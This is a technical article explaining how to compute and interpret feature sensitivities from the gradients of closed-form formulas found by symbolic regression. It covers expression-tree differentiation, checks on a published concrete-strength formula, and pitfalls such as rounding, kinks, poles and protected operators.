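# Reading Feature Sensitivities from the Gradient of a Closed-Form Explanation

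## What a closed-form explanation is and what its gradient measures

A closed-form explanation is a finite formula, built from familiar functions such as powers, logarithms and exponentials, that either serves as a predictive model or imitates one. Its inputs are features, which are measured quantities such as a patient's age or the amount of water in a concrete mix, and its output is a prediction. Because the formula is short and explicit, an analyst can differentiate it to find the rate at which the prediction changes as one feature changes and the others stay fixed. Analysts use these rates to find out which features a prediction depends on most, and sometimes to decide which feature to change, though that decision requires far more evidence.

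A small example is enough to show most of the ideas:

f(x1, x2) = 10 ln(x1) + 0.5 x1 x2

Here ln is the natural logarithm. At the point (4, 2), where x1 is 4 and x2 is 2, the first term is about 13.86 and the second is 4, so f is about 17.86.

### Symbolic regression

Ordinary regression takes a form chosen in advance, often a straight line, and fits only its constants to the data. Symbolic regression also searches over the structure of the formula. Given a table of features and outcomes, it could find the logarithm and the product in f without anyone having proposed either.

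Programs usually store a candidate formula as an expression tree. Each leaf holds a constant or a feature, and each inner node applies a function to the nodes below it (Aldeia and de França, 2024, *Interpretability in Symbolic Regression*). The tree for f has an addition at the top, with the logarithm term on one branch and the product term on the other. Genetic programming, the classic search method, starts with a population of random trees. It selects parents, giving better odds to trees that fit the data well. It then recombines their branches, randomly changes the offspring and has them compete for places in the next generation. When the stopping rule is met, the program returns the best tree it has.

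A very long formula can fit the data closely and still be useless to a reader, so many programs weigh accuracy against length. *SeqMaestro* (2026), which describes a tool for drawing biological hypotheses from nucleotide sequences, uses the search program PySR for this. PySR returns the most accurate formula it found at each level of complexity, and the analyst decides how much accuracy to give up for a shorter formula. Complexity is the number of operations, features and constants in the formula, so f has a complexity of ten, with five operations, three appearances of a feature and two constants.

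Researchers have recently begun using language models in the search. In the method of Saveliev, Holt and colleagues (2026), a language model proposes candidate terms, and the program scores each term by its influence instead of relying on a single error score for the whole formula.

### The formula as model and the formula as surrogate

What a fitted formula explains depends on where the outcomes in the table came from. If they are measurements, the formula is itself the predictive model. If they are another model's outputs, the formula is a surrogate for that model, which is the black box. The survey *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) treats learning a relationship from raw data separately from approximating a trained neural network.

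A formula can be the model itself, with no separate model making the predictions. For example, de Franca and Aldeia (2019), in *Interaction-Transformation Evolutionary Algorithm for Symbolic Regression*, fitted a five-term formula that predicts the compressive strength of concrete from the ingredients of the mix and its age.

Makinoshima, Mitomi and colleagues (2024) give a less obvious example in *Fully Data-Driven but Interpretable Human Behavioural Modelling with Differentiable Discrete Choice Model*. They train a small neural network to predict choices such as train or car. The network takes logarithms of the features, forms weighted sums, applies exponentials and forms weighted sums again. The trained weights are therefore exactly the exponents and coefficients of a formula for utility, the value a person places on each option. Because the formula is equivalent to the network, it counts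 as the model even though neural-network training produced it.

A surrogate only approximates the model it explains. Alaa and van der Schaar (2019), in *Demystifying Black-box Models with Symbolic Metamodels*, call theirs a "model of a model". They assume only that one can feed feature values into the black box and read its output. Their algorithm draws feature values at random, collects the black box's outputs, and adjusts a formula to reduce the mean squared difference between its outputs and the black box's.

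In one application, they trained XGBoost, a method that adds up many decision trees, on the records of 2,000 breast cancer patients to predict death within five years. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by risk, XGBoost scored 0.833, against 0.762 for PREDICT, the risk equation most commonly used in practice. However, clinical guidelines require a risk model to be a transparent equation. A surrogate formula can meet that requirement and, if it imitates XGBoost closely, keep much of its accuracy.

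Such formulas can be short. The algorithm in *Learning outside the Black-Box* (2020) uses one to five terms to approximate a black box fitted to a real-world dataset, though each term is a flexible special function that may be less familiar than a logarithm. A surrogate can also cover just one part of a network. *Symbolic Distillation of GNNs*, a tutorial for the SymTorch software, fits a formula to the component of a neural network that represents interactions between particles, to derive the force between them.

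When the formula is a surrogate, the black box may mispredict the outcomes, and the formula may also misrepresent the black box's predictions. Aldeia and de França list both errors among the causes of wrong explanations, and warn against blaming the explanation method for a fault in the model.

### From a slope to a gradient

The slope of a straight line is its rise divided by its run. The slope of a curve at a point is the slope of the line that just touches it there, and it can change from point to point. A formula with two features describes a surface, whose slope at a point depends on direction, so the analyst varies one feature at a time. With x2 fixed at 2, f becomes a curve in x1 alone. The slope of that curve at x1 = 4 is the partial derivative of f with respect to x1 at (4, 2).

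*Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard definition of the derivative as the change in the prediction divided by the step h in the feature, in the limit as h shrinks towards zero. For f at (4, 2), a step of 1 in x1 changes the prediction by 3.23 per unit, a step of 0.1 by 3.47 and a step of 0.01 by 3.497, approaching the limit of 3.5.

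Calculus gives the limit directly. The partial derivative of f with respect to x1 is 10/x1 + 0.5 x2, which equals 2.5 + 1 = 3.5 at (4, 2). The partial derivative with respect to x2 is 0.5 x1, which equals 2 at the same point. The gradient of f at (4, 2) is the list of both numbers, (3.5, 2). Each entry is a sensitivity, which is the partial derivative with respect to one feature at a stated point.

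The 3.5 means that at (4, 2), with x2 held at 2, f rises at 3.5 units per unit of x1, so an increase of 0.01 in x1 adds about 0.035 to the prediction. The 2 means that with x1 held at 4, f rises at 2 units per unit of x2, so an increase of 0.01 in x2 adds 0.02.

A marginal effect is the change in the prediction per unit of a feature, with the other features held fixed. The terminology varies. In *Model to Meaning*, a textbook on interpreting statistical models, Arel-Bundock (2026) uses "slope" and "marginal effect" interchangeably for the partial derivative, and notes in the chapter *Slopes* that other disciplines call it a trend, a velocity or a partial effect. Aldeia and de França use "partial effect" because they think "marginal effect" can mislead. Scholbeck and colleagues also use "marginal effect" for the change in prediction over a step, such as one unit, which differs from the derivative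 when the formula is curved.

### Why one coefficient is not enough

In a linear model the distinction between a coefficient and a sensitivity never comes up. The gradient of 3.5 x1 + 2 x2 is (3.5, 2) at every point, so whoever reads the coefficients has read the sensitivities. The constants in f are 10 and 0.5, and neither is a sensitivity at (4, 2). The gradient also moves with the point:

| Point (x1, x2) | f | Sensitivity to x1 | Sensitivity to x2 |
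|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1.00 | 11 | 0.5 |
| (4, 2) | 17.86 | 3.5 | 2 |
| (4, 6) | 25.86 | 5.5 | 2 |
| (10, 2) | 33.03 | 2 | 5 |

The logarithm makes the sensitivity to x1 fall as x1 grows. The product term makes each feature's sensitivity depend on the value of the other, so raising x2 from 2 to 6 raises the sensitivity to x1 from 3.5 to 5.5. Which feature matters more to f therefore depends on the point. At (1, 2), f is 22 times as sensitive to x1 as to x2, while at (10, 2) it is less than half as sensitive to x1 as to x2.

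Even in a model with a single coefficient, the slope can change with the feature's value. Arel-Bundock simulates a logistic regression, which bends a straight line into an S-shaped curve of probabilities, with a true coefficient of 0.5. The estimated slope of the probability is 0.014 where the feature equals −5, 0.098 at 0, and 0.009 at 10. In the concrete formula of de Franca and Aldeia, age has a large effect on predicted strength early on and almost none later. Some formulas are still linear in some features. Two features enter the *SeqMaestro* formula linearly, so the coefficient of each is its slope everywhere, as in a linear model.

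A sensitivity is a rate of change at a point, whereas an attribution is a share of one prediction measured against a baseline. A Shapley value, for example, is a feature's share of the gap between that prediction and the average prediction. Scholbeck and colleagues similarly write that marginal effects explain changes in a prediction, while most other methods explain its level.

### Where the practice comes from

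Econometricians and social scientists have long interpreted partial derivatives as effects, and statistical packages such as Stata have long had a command for marginal effects. The sensitivity that Makinoshima and colleagues compute from their utility formula is what economists call marginal utility.

Two papers from 2019 interpret the derivatives of fitted formulas in a similar way. Alaa and van der Schaar built feature-importance scores from the gradients of their surrogates and, for comparison, from those of an ordinary symbolic regression model. In a paper first posted in 2019 and revised in 2020, de Franca and Aldeia proposed returning a feature's importance as an expression instead of a single value, since the derivative of a formula is another formula.

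Applied researchers use such derivatives too. *Integrating machine learning and symbolic regression for predicting damage initiation* (2025) differentiates a PySR formula for the load at which damage begins in bolted joints and interprets each partial derivative as a sensitivity. *Rethinking catalysis* (2026) does the same with formulas that relate materials' properties to their catalytic performance.

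### The formula, the black box and the world

Suppose f is a surrogate for a black box that predicts a real outcome, and an analyst reports a sensitivity of 3.5 to x1 at (4, 2). The report could be a claim about the formula, the black box or the world, and each claim needs its own evidence.

Anyone can check a claim about the formula's sensitivity to a feature by hand, using only calculus. The check requires no data, and because a formula has a gradient even when it fits nothing, the check can't show whether the formula fits.

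If we read the same number as a claim about the black box, it means that the black box's output rises at about 3.5 per unit of x1 near that point. The evidence for this is gradient fidelity, the match between the partial derivatives of the surrogate and those of the black box. Fitting procedures normally report value fidelity, the match between the two models' outputs. The error that Alaa and van der Schaar minimise compares outputs and has no term for derivatives. Their breast cancer case shows how much the two kinds of fidelity can differ. XGBoost, the black box in that case, is a sum of decision trees and predicts in flat steps. Scholbeck and colleagues point out that the derivative of such a model is zero at most observations. A smooth formula could track those steps closely and still slope clearly upward in tumour size for a patient at whom XGBoost's derivative is exactly zero.

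The claim about the world is that changing x1 would change the outcome itself at this rate. Supporting it requires evidence about how the data arose, either an experiment or a defensible argument about causes. Aldeia and de França recount a case in which researchers inspected a readable, rule-based model of the risk of dying from pneumonia and found that it gave patients with asthma a lower risk. The medicine those patients took turned out to account for the difference. The researchers had read the model correctly, but a hospital would have been badly wrong to conclude that asthma is protective. Asthma is a yes-or-no feature and has no derivative, but people can make the same mistake with a sensitivity.

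If the formula is itself the model, there is no black box to compare it with, but we still have to ask whether its gradient describes the world. The concrete formula's partial derivative with respect to water holds every other ingredient fixed. But its features are measured in kilograms per cubic metre of mixture, and a cubic metre that holds more water will generally hold less of something else.

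## How the gradient is computed from the fitted formula

An expression tree splits a formula into single operations. Each operation has a known derivative, and the chain rule combines these derivatives into the derivative of the whole formula. This works for any formula built from standard functions. Some researchers restrict the form of their formulas, which gives the derivative a simple pattern.

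### The chain rule on an expression tree

The chain rule applies when a feature x affects the output y through an intermediate quantity u. If u rises by 2 per unit of x, and y rises by 5 per unit of u, then y rises by 10 per unit of x. *On the Equivalence of Forward Mode Automatic Differentiation and Symbolic Differentiation* (Laue, 2019) reduces the rules of school calculus to two cases. At a node with one input, such as a logarithm, we multiply the derivative of the operation by the derivative of its input. At a node with two inputs, such as a product, we do the same for each input and add the results.

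To find the sensitivity of f = 10 ln(x1) + 0.5 x1 x2 to x1 at the point (4, 2), we give each x1 leaf in the expression tree a derivative of 1 and give x2 and the constants a derivative of 0. We then work up the tree, applying the differentiation rule at each node. A second pass, with a derivative of 1 for x2 and 0 for x1, gives the sensitivity to x2.

| Node | Value | Derivative in x1 | Derivative in x2 |
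|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| x2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| ln(x1) | 1.386 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 0 |
| 10 ln(x1) | 13.863 | 2.5 | 0 |
| x1 x2 | 8 | 1 × 2 + 4 × 0 = 2 | 0 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 4 |
| 0.5 x1 x2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| f | 17.863 | 3.5 | 2 |

The last row holds the gradient, (3.5, 2). Two branches connect the feature x1 to the top of the tree, and its sensitivity, 3.5, is the sum of their contributions, 2.5 and 1.

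The calculation can also run from the top down, finding how fast f changes with each node. It starts at f itself, where the rate is 1. f changes by 10 per unit of ln(x1) and by 0.5 per unit of the product x1 x2. At the leaves, this gives 10 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.5 for x1 and 0.5 × 4 = 2 for x2. One downward pass gives every sensitivity, whereas the upward calculation needs one pass per feature.

### Symbolic and automatic differentiation

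Symbolic differentiation applies the rules of differentiation to the formula and returns another formula, which for x1 is 10/x1 + 0.5 x2. Automatic differentiation applies the same rules to the numbers at one point, as in the table, and returns 3.5. Both results are exact up to the computer's rounding.

A reader can learn more from the formula than from its value at a single point. For example, a reader can see that 10/x1 + 0.5 x2 is positive whenever both features are positive. An analyst with only automatic differentiation would have to evaluate many points to suspect this, and still wouldn't know the sign between them.

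The usual objection to symbolic differentiation is that it can produce very long expressions, a problem known as expression swell. In *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning*, Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015) warn that careless use can make expressions exponentially larger than the original. Their example starts with x and repeatedly replaces the current expression l with 4l(1 − l). After three steps, the unsimplified derivative is a sum of four long products. *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) also treats swell as the general problem with the symbolic approach, one that automatic differentiation avoids by working only with values.

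Laue disputes the diagnosis because the function in the example already grows quickly when written out in terms of x, before differentiation. Each step uses the previous expression twice. A program can avoid this growth by storing each repeated part once and referring back to it. For an expression tree of size n, Laue finds that the size of the derivative grows at most in proportion to n if the program shares repeated parts, and to n² if it copies them. When the program shares parts and stores results, symbolic differentiation performs the same operations as the upward form of automatic differentiation.

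Expression swell is mostly not a concern for fitted formulas, because the search has already kept them short. The formula f has a complexity of ten, while its derivative with respect to x1 has a complexity of seven and its derivative with respect to x2 has a complexity of three.

Speed matters when an analyst wants gradients at thousands of points or for hundreds of features. Baydin and colleagues timed three methods on a function from physical chemistry. With 50 variables, top-down automatic differentiation took about twice as long as evaluating the function once, bottom-up took 7.7 times as long, and estimating the gradient from small steps in each variable took 28.6 times as long. With eight variables, the figures were 2.2, 2.7 and 6.9. At that size, all three are fast enough for a short formula, so the analyst can use the symbolic derivative because it is readable and check it with automatic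 differentiation.

### Sums of transformed products

De Franca and Aldeia's algorithm, ITEA, searches only among formulas of one form. The restriction shrinks the search space and rules out overly complicated expressions. It also makes the derivatives easy to automate. For unrestricted formulas, they argued, symbolic differentiation is often costly and may return a complex expression, while automatic differentiation returns a function that is itself a black box. The form is:

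f(x) = w0 + Σ wi · ti(pi(x))

Each pi is a product of features raised to whole-number powers, each ti is a function of one input such as a logarithm or a sine, and each wi is a fitted weight. Functions never sit inside other functions, so the chain rule applies once per term. If kij is the power of feature xj in product pi, the sensitivity to xj is

∂f/∂xj = Σ wi · ti′(pi(x)) · kij · pi(x) / xj

where ti′ is the derivative of ti. One of the formulas that de Franca and Aldeia use as an illustration is 3.5 sin(x1² x2) + 5 ln(x2³/x1). The rule gives 7 x1 x2 cos(x1² x2) − 5/x1 for x1.

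Logarithm terms simplify further because the derivative of ln(p) is 1/p, which cancels the p in the rule and leaves wi kij / xj. The term's contribution to the sensitivity then depends only on xj, even when the product contains other features.

If a feature xj is zero and enters the product squared, the rule's division by xj gives zero over zero, although the derivative of xj² at zero is 0. To avoid this, a program should lower the power of xj by one instead of dividing.

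### Symbolic metamodels and Meijer G-functions

Alaa and van der Schaar restricted the form differently. Their symbolic metamodels, as implemented, add one function of each feature and one function of each pairwise product:

g(x) = Σ gi(xi) + Σ gij(xi xj)

The sensitivity to xi is gi′(xi) plus xj · gij′(xi xj) for each other feature xj. The running example has this form, with g1(x1) = 10 ln(x1) and g12(x1 x2) = 0.5 x1 x2, so its sensitivity to x1 is 10/x1 + 0.5 x2, as before.

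The functions gi and gij are Meijer G-functions, a family of one-input functions with several adjustable parameters. Some parameter settings give x, e^(−x), ln(1 + x), a cosine or an arctangent, and the settings in between give functions without familiar names. A fitting program can therefore move from one kind of function to another by adjusting these parameters, without having to choose the kind in advance.

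Alaa and van der Schaar fit the formula using an approximate gradient with respect to its parameters, then explain a prediction using the exact gradient with respect to the features. The sensitivities always have a closed form because the derivative of a G-function with respect to its input is also a G-function.

The closed form may not be readable. Abroshan, Mishra and Khalili (2023), in *Symbolic Metamodels for Interpreting Black-boxes Using Primitive Functions*, point out that the fitted parameters almost never give a function with a familiar name, and that evaluating a single G-function takes about one to four seconds. In such cases the analyst has a symbolic derivative in principle, but only its numerical values in practice.

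The form also cannot represent the product of three features, as Abroshan and colleagues note, so x2 can change the sensitivity to x1, but the size of that change cannot depend on x3. The number of terms is a burden as well. With ten features, the formula has 55 terms, and the sensitivity to any one feature has ten.

### Symbolic Pursuit

*Learning outside the Black-Box* introduced an algorithm called Symbolic Pursuit to shorten these formulas. It keeps the G-functions but applies each one to a weighted sum of all the features. It adds terms one at a time, fitting each to the error that remains, and readjusts the earlier terms as it goes. Term k has the form wk · gk(zk), where

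zk = (vk1 x1 + … + vkd xd) / (‖vk‖ √d)

Here d is the number of features, the vkj are the weights in the sum, and ‖vk‖ is the length of the list of weights. The division keeps zk within the range where G-functions behave well, and the algorithm replaces negative sums with zero. The sensitivity to xj is

Σ wk · gk′(zk) · vkj / (‖vk‖ √d)

summed over the terms whose weighted sum is positive. At the point where a sum crosses zero the formula can have a kink, and there the derivative may not exist.

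If the formula has a single term, which sufficed in 15 of the 50 fits to real data, the rule makes each feature's sensitivity equal to g1′(z1) times a constant for that feature. The gradient can grow or shrink from one point to another, but the ratio between any two sensitivities never changes. The formula therefore ranks the features identically for every case, and the ranking comes from the chosen form as much as from the black box.

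Symbolic Pursuit can represent the product x1 x2, although Abroshan and colleagues say it cannot. The product equals (x1 + x2)²/4 − (x1 − x2)²/4, a combination of squares of weighted sums. Since the algorithm cuts negative sums off at zero, the last square takes two terms, one for x1 − x2 and one for x2 − x1. The derivative with respect to x1 is (x1 + x2)/2 − (x1 − x2)/2 = x2, as it should be. A fairer criticism is that few readers would recognise a product in the three printed terms.

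### Trees of primitive functions

Abroshan and colleagues replaced the G-functions with five simple ones: a cubic polynomial, an exponential, a sine, a logarithm, and a ratio of the form ax/(bx² + cx + d). Their formulas have three layers. Inner functions transform single features, middle nodes add some of the results, and outer functions transform the sums before a final addition. Genetic programming chooses the connections and the kinds of function, and gradient descent fits the constants by repeatedly adjusting them in the direction that reduces the error.

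The sensitivity to a feature is a sum over the middle nodes that the feature feeds. Each node contributes the derivative of its outer function, evaluated at the node's sum, times the derivative of the inner function. All five functions have short derivatives. For example, the derivative of the ratio is a(d − bx²)/(bx² + cx + d)².

Abroshan and colleagues print one fitted formula, a surrogate for e^(−3x0 + x1):

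g = 0.854 exp(−2.438 sin(1.371 x0 − 0.0318) + 0.684 x1 / (0.016 x1² + 0.204 x1 + 0.426))

The outer exponential is its own derivative, so the sensitivity of g to x0 is g × (−2.438) × 1.371 × cos(1.371 x0 − 0.0318). At (0.5, 0.5) this is −0.98. The function that g approximates has a derivative of −1.10 there, although the two outputs, 0.369 and 0.368, are almost identical. The chain rule gives the correct derivative of g, so the gap of about 11 per cent comes from the fit.

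Readable building blocks also made the method faster. Explaining one neural network took 45 minutes on a personal computer, against 215 for Symbolic Pursuit.

### Current methods

Current tools mostly search unrestricted expression trees, so the general chain rule has replaced the special derivative rules. *Angular Coefficients from Interpretable Machine Learning with Symbolic Regression* (2025), a study in particle physics, evolves such trees with PySR. *New Closed-Form Approximations in Statistical Mechanics Obtained by Symbolic Regression* (2026) uses two other programs, DSO and PyOperon, and notes that closed forms are easy to manipulate analytically. One of the random changes it describes replaces a branch with a smaller part of that branch. Shorter formulas usually have shorter derivatives, so this change helps keep both the model and its gradient readable.

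Derivatives can also guide the search for the formula, before it is fitted. *Scientific Machine Learning-assisted Model Discovery from Telemetry Data* (2026) starts with a thermal model that includes a learned correction. It computes the correction's partial derivatives with respect to its many inputs, keeps the seven most influential inputs, and passes them to symbolic regression along with three parameters.

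In *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates*, Ibata, Tenachi and colleagues (2026) fit a neural network to the data and use its derivatives to discover how the unknown formula divides into simpler parts. If a formula is the sum of a part that depends only on x1 and a part that depends only on x2, its sensitivity to x1 does not change with x2, so the mixed second derivative is zero. For f, this derivative is 0.5, so f is not such a sum. A similar test detects products.

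These tests need accurate derivatives. Ibata and colleagues report that errors of around 10 per cent in the second derivatives make the test for sums unreliable. Their network's first derivatives were about 1,400 times as accurate, at the median, as those of an ordinary network trained with a standard method. The method exactly recovered all 120 equations in a noise-free physics benchmark. The finished expression tree supplies exact gradients and second derivatives of the fitted formula.

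*SeqMaestro* prints the PySR formula in full but explains it with plots of Shapley values instead of reporting derivatives. When a feature enters the formula on its own, its points in the plot form a curve whose slope is the feature's partial derivative, so the reader can recover the sensitivity. The points form a band with no single slope when the feature interacts with another.

### The concrete formula worked through

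The five-term formula for concrete strength from de Franca and Aldeia shows what can go wrong between a correct rule and a published derivative. With names in place of symbols, it predicts strength as the sum of a constant, 156.242, and these terms:

- −0.003 √(water × fine aggregate × age)
- −11.762 ln(coarse aggregate × fine aggregate² / (cement² × age))
- 5.790 tanh(cement² × water × superplasticizer² / (coarse aggregate² × age))
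- −0.288 × water
- 0.000 × slag × water² × fine aggregate²

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 and is almost flat away from zero. One of the paper's two example mixes, at age 3, contains 178 kg of cement, 129.8 of slag, 179.9 of water, 3.6 of superplasticizer, 1,007.3 of coarse aggregate and 746.8 of fine aggregate per cubic metre. It also contains fly ash, which the formula does not use.

For cement, the logarithm term has a weight of −11.762 and a power of −2, so its derivative is 23.52/cement, or 0.132 at 178 kg. The input to tanh is about 24 at this mix, where the function is flat to well beyond computer precision, so the tanh term adds effectively nothing and the cement sensitivity is 0.132.

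The derivative printed in the paper's appendix gives a different answer because it contains ln(p′)/p instead of the correct p′/p, where p is the product inside the logarithm and p′ is its derivative apart from the constant factor. At this mix, p is 5,910 and p′ is 33.2, so the correct sensitivity is 23.52 × 33.2/5,910 = 0.132. The printed expression gives 23.52 × 3.50/5,910 = 0.014, which is more than nine times too small.

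The same slip appears throughout the table of derivatives. Each nonlinear term applies its own function to the inner derivative, which should be left unchanged. The printed derivative for water also omits the −0.288.

### Catching the error with finite differences

A finite-difference check uses only the original formula. We raise one feature by a small step h, lower it by the same step, and divide the difference between the two predictions by 2h, holding the other features fixed. For cement, we use a step of 1 and leave out the slag term, which cancels because it does not contain cement. The formula then gives 6.3016 at 179 kg and 6.0373 at 177 kg. Half the difference is 0.132, which agrees with the recomputed derivative and rules out 0.014.

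The table repeats the check for every feature in the formula, with a step of 0.01.

| Feature | Recomputed derivative | Derivative as printed | Finite difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cement | 0.132 | 0.014 | 0.132 |
| Slag | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Water | −0.293 | 0.000 | −0.293 |
| Superplasticizer | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Coarse aggregate | −0.0117 | −0.0035 | −0.0117 |
| Fine aggregate | −0.0328 | −0.0082 | −0.0328 |
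| Age | 3.603 | 0.015 | 3.603 |

A reader relying on the printed derivatives would conclude that water has no effect and that a unit of age matters about as much as a kilogram of cement. Under the formula, a unit of age matters about 27 times as much. The paper's plots may still be correct despite these misprints, because the plotting code may have used the correct rule.

Baydin and colleagues describe two errors, one that grows with the step size and one that grows as the step shrinks. A large step averages over the curve, while a tiny one leaves two nearly equal predictions whose difference is mostly rounding error. With a step h of 10^(−14), 178 + h rounds to 178 in standard double-precision arithmetic, and the estimated sensitivity is exactly zero. Using a step on both sides, as here, reduces the error from curvature. Trying several step sizes also helps, by showing whether the estimate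 settles.

Checking the gradient at one point is not enough. The printed expression for superplasticizer is wrong, but its row still agrees in all three columns because tanh is flat at this mix, so any multiple of its slope is zero. If we reduce the superplasticizer to 0.7 kg and keep everything else the same, the correct derivative is 7.21, but the printed expression gives 4.75. The test points should include some where each term is changing.

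### What rounding can erase

The zeros in the slag row come instead from rounding. The paper rounds coefficients to three decimal places and prints the slag coefficient as 0.000, so the actual value could be anywhere between −0.0005 and 0.0005. That coefficient multiplies water² × fine aggregate², which is about 1.8 × 10^10 at this mix. The slag sensitivity could therefore be anywhere between minus nine million and plus nine million, so the printed formula contains no usable information about slag.

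A coefficient of 7.3 × 10^(−12) would make slag matter as much as cement. It would also affect the other features in the term, shrinking the water sensitivity from −0.293 to about −0.103 and moving the fine aggregate sensitivity from −0.033 to about +0.013. These figures are hypothetical because the paper does not print the actual coefficient, but they show that the lost digits could alter three entries of the gradient.

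Less extreme rounding also affects the computed sensitivities. The coefficient printed as −0.003 could be anything from −0.0035 to −0.0025, so the age sensitivity could be anywhere from 3.55 to 3.66.

Finite differences on the printed formula cannot reveal this problem. They return zero for slag, as the printed derivative does, because both use the same rounded coefficient. The check must use the stored model with all its digits. Authors can avoid the loss in publication by rounding to significant figures instead of decimal places, so that a coefficient of 0.0000000000073 appears as 7.3 × 10^(−12). They can also rescale the features before fitting, which keeps the coefficients closer in size.

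## Where the formula is smooth enough to differentiate

The chain rule gives a correct derivative only if every operation in the formula has a derivative at the value it receives. Quotients, logarithms, roots and maxima all lack a derivative at some inputs. A program may still return a number at those inputs, so an analyst needs to know where they are before reading the gradient.

### What smoothness allows a reader to say

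A formula is continuous at a point if we can keep the change in its output as small as we like by keeping the change in the features small enough. Nearly identical cases then get nearly the same prediction.

A formula is differentiable at a point if a flat surface approximates it there so well that the error shrinks faster than the step. A reader can then estimate the effect of a small step by multiplying each sensitivity by the change in its feature and adding the results. The running example, f = 10 ln(x1) + 0.5 x1 x2, has the gradient (3.5, 2) at (4, 2). Raising both features by 0.01 should therefore add about 0.035 + 0.02 = 0.055, and the actual increase is 0.05502.

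This adding up can fail even where every partial derivative exists. The function set of de Franca and Aldeia includes the square root of an absolute value, so their algorithm could return √|x1 x2|. At (0, 0) both partial derivatives are 0, because the output is 0 whenever either feature is 0. But raising both features by 0.01 raises the output by 0.01, while the gradient predicts no change.

If the partial derivatives exist around a point and are continuous there, the formula is differentiable and this cannot happen. Similar cases then have similar sensitivities. An analyst relies on this when reporting one patient's sensitivity as typical of similar patients.

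A positive derivative shows that the output rises from one end of a range to the other only if the formula is continuous throughout the range. Isolated kinks don't affect this conclusion, but a single downward jump can leave the output lower at the end than at the start.

### Kinks

Absolute values, maxima and minima produce kinks, where the formula is continuous but its slope changes abruptly. The slope of |x − 3| is −1 below 3 and 1 above it, so cases at 2.99 and 3.01 get the same prediction but opposite sensitivities. The derivative does not exist at 3, though a finite difference with equal steps on both sides returns 0. Reporting both one-sided slopes describes the sensitivity at a kink accurately.

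Symbolic Pursuit's formulas can have kinks because each term applies a function to the maximum of 0 and a weighted sum of features. Where the sum turns positive, the term abruptly starts contributing to the sensitivities unless its function is flat at 0. Squares are flat at 0, so the three squares that represent the product x1 x2 create no kinks.

The maximum also sets every negative sum to 0, and *Learning outside the Black-Box* warns that its special functions may be undefined at 0 and 1. Rescaling the features to lie strictly between 0 and 1, as the paper suggests, keeps the sums below 1. A sum with negative weights can still become 0, so it is worth checking what each term returns at 0.

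### Poles and the edges of the domain

A pole is a point near which the output grows without limit in magnitude, usually because a denominator reaches zero. The formula 1/(x − 2) gives −100 at 1.99 and 100 at 2.01. Its derivative is −10,000 at both points, even though the output is 200 higher at the second.

A formula can fit the data well and still have a pole. The search scores a formula only at the rows of its table, so it doesn't penalize a pole between two rows. For example, if a feature x takes only whole numbers, 1/(x − 2.5) stays between −2 and 2 in the data, despite its pole at x = 2.5.

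Logarithms and square roots are undefined for negative inputs, and their slopes grow without limit near 0. In the running example, the sensitivity to x1 is 10/x1 + 0.5 x2, which reaches 1,001 at x1 = 0.01 and x2 = 2. At x1 = −4, with x2 still 2, f has no value, but its derivative formula still returns −1.5. A program that stores only the derivative will report that number without a warning. The square root has a value at 0 but no finite slope there, and the same is true of the arcsine at −1 and 1, where its domain ends.

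Aldeia and de França state that differentiating such models automatically requires every function available to the search to be differentiable. Their function sets include logarithms, square roots and arcsines, which are differentiable only inside their domains.

### Protected operators

Many search programs avoid undefined results by replacing them with a constant or by changing the input. Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *SymbolLM-FE*, run symbolic regression on tables of data and have a language model turn the resulting formulas into new features for a predictor. Their operator list contains four protections:

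| Operation | Protected version | Effect on the derivative |
|---|---|---|
| x/y | Returns 1 if y = 0 | None exists at y = 0, and the pole on either side remains |
| 1/x | Returns 0 if x = 0 | None exists at x = 0, and the pole on either side remains |
| ln(x) | Uses the absolute value of x, and returns 0 if x = 0 | The slope changes sign for negative x |
| √x | Uses the absolute value of x | The slope changes sign for negative x and has no limit near 0 |

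The protected 1/x is finite everywhere, but it jumps at x = 0 and so has no sensitivity there. A finite difference with a step of 0.001 on each side of 0 still gives a slope of plus one million, although the actual slope at both of those points is minus one million. Automatic differentiation returns 0 if it follows the program's branch for x = 0, because that branch is a constant.

The protected logarithm causes a less visible problem. It gives the running example a value at x1 = −4, so the −1.5 from before becomes a correct derivative. But if all the data have positive x1, no observation supports the formula's behaviour at −4, which is a mirror image that the program added.

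De Franca and Aldeia instead object that protection can slow the search, because a large branch of the tree may just return the constant substituted for an evaluation error. Their algorithm discards any term that fails on the training data, and an analyst can add protection afterwards in case a term fails on a new observation. They also mention replacements that work for every input, such as the analytical quotient, x/√(1 + y²). It is smooth everywhere, but it approaches x/|y| when |y| is large, so it loses the sign of the denominator.

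### A tangent of a tangent

Cheng and colleagues describe all their operators as protected, but their list gives no protection for the tangent. An unprotected tangent rarely causes an error on a computer. The function has a pole at π/2, but standard floating-point arithmetic cannot store π/2 exactly, so the program returns about 1.6 × 10^16 instead of failing. Cheng and colleagues report that every formula from their search gave numerically valid predictions, but a formula with many poles can also give such predictions.

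One of their formulas is tan(−0.607 − tan(x)), where x is a passenger's age. The data come from Spaceship Titanic, a practice competition on the data-science site Kaggle. It is set in the year 2912, and the task is to predict which passengers a space-time anomaly transported to another dimension. The chain rule gives the derivative:

−(1 + tan²(0.607 + tan(x))) · (1 + tan²(x))

Each bracketed factor is at least 1, so the derivative is −1 or lower wherever it exists. This doesn't by itself show that older passengers always score lower.

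That does not follow, because the formula jumps at its poles. As x approaches a pole from below, the output falls without limit, and just past the pole it falls again from arbitrarily large positive values. The inner tangent takes every real value between two of its consecutive poles, so the outer tangent has infinitely many poles in that interval. These cluster near the inner tangent's poles.

Cheng and colleagues do not state how they scaled age, and the meaning of the formula depends on it. If x is age in years, four consecutive ages give:

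| Age | Output | Derivative |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.31 | −6.6 |
| 21 | 1.31 | −9.1 |
| 22 | −0.71 | −1.5 |
| 23 | 1.39 | −10.3 |

The derivative is negative in every row, but the output rises from 20 to 21 and again from 22 to 23.

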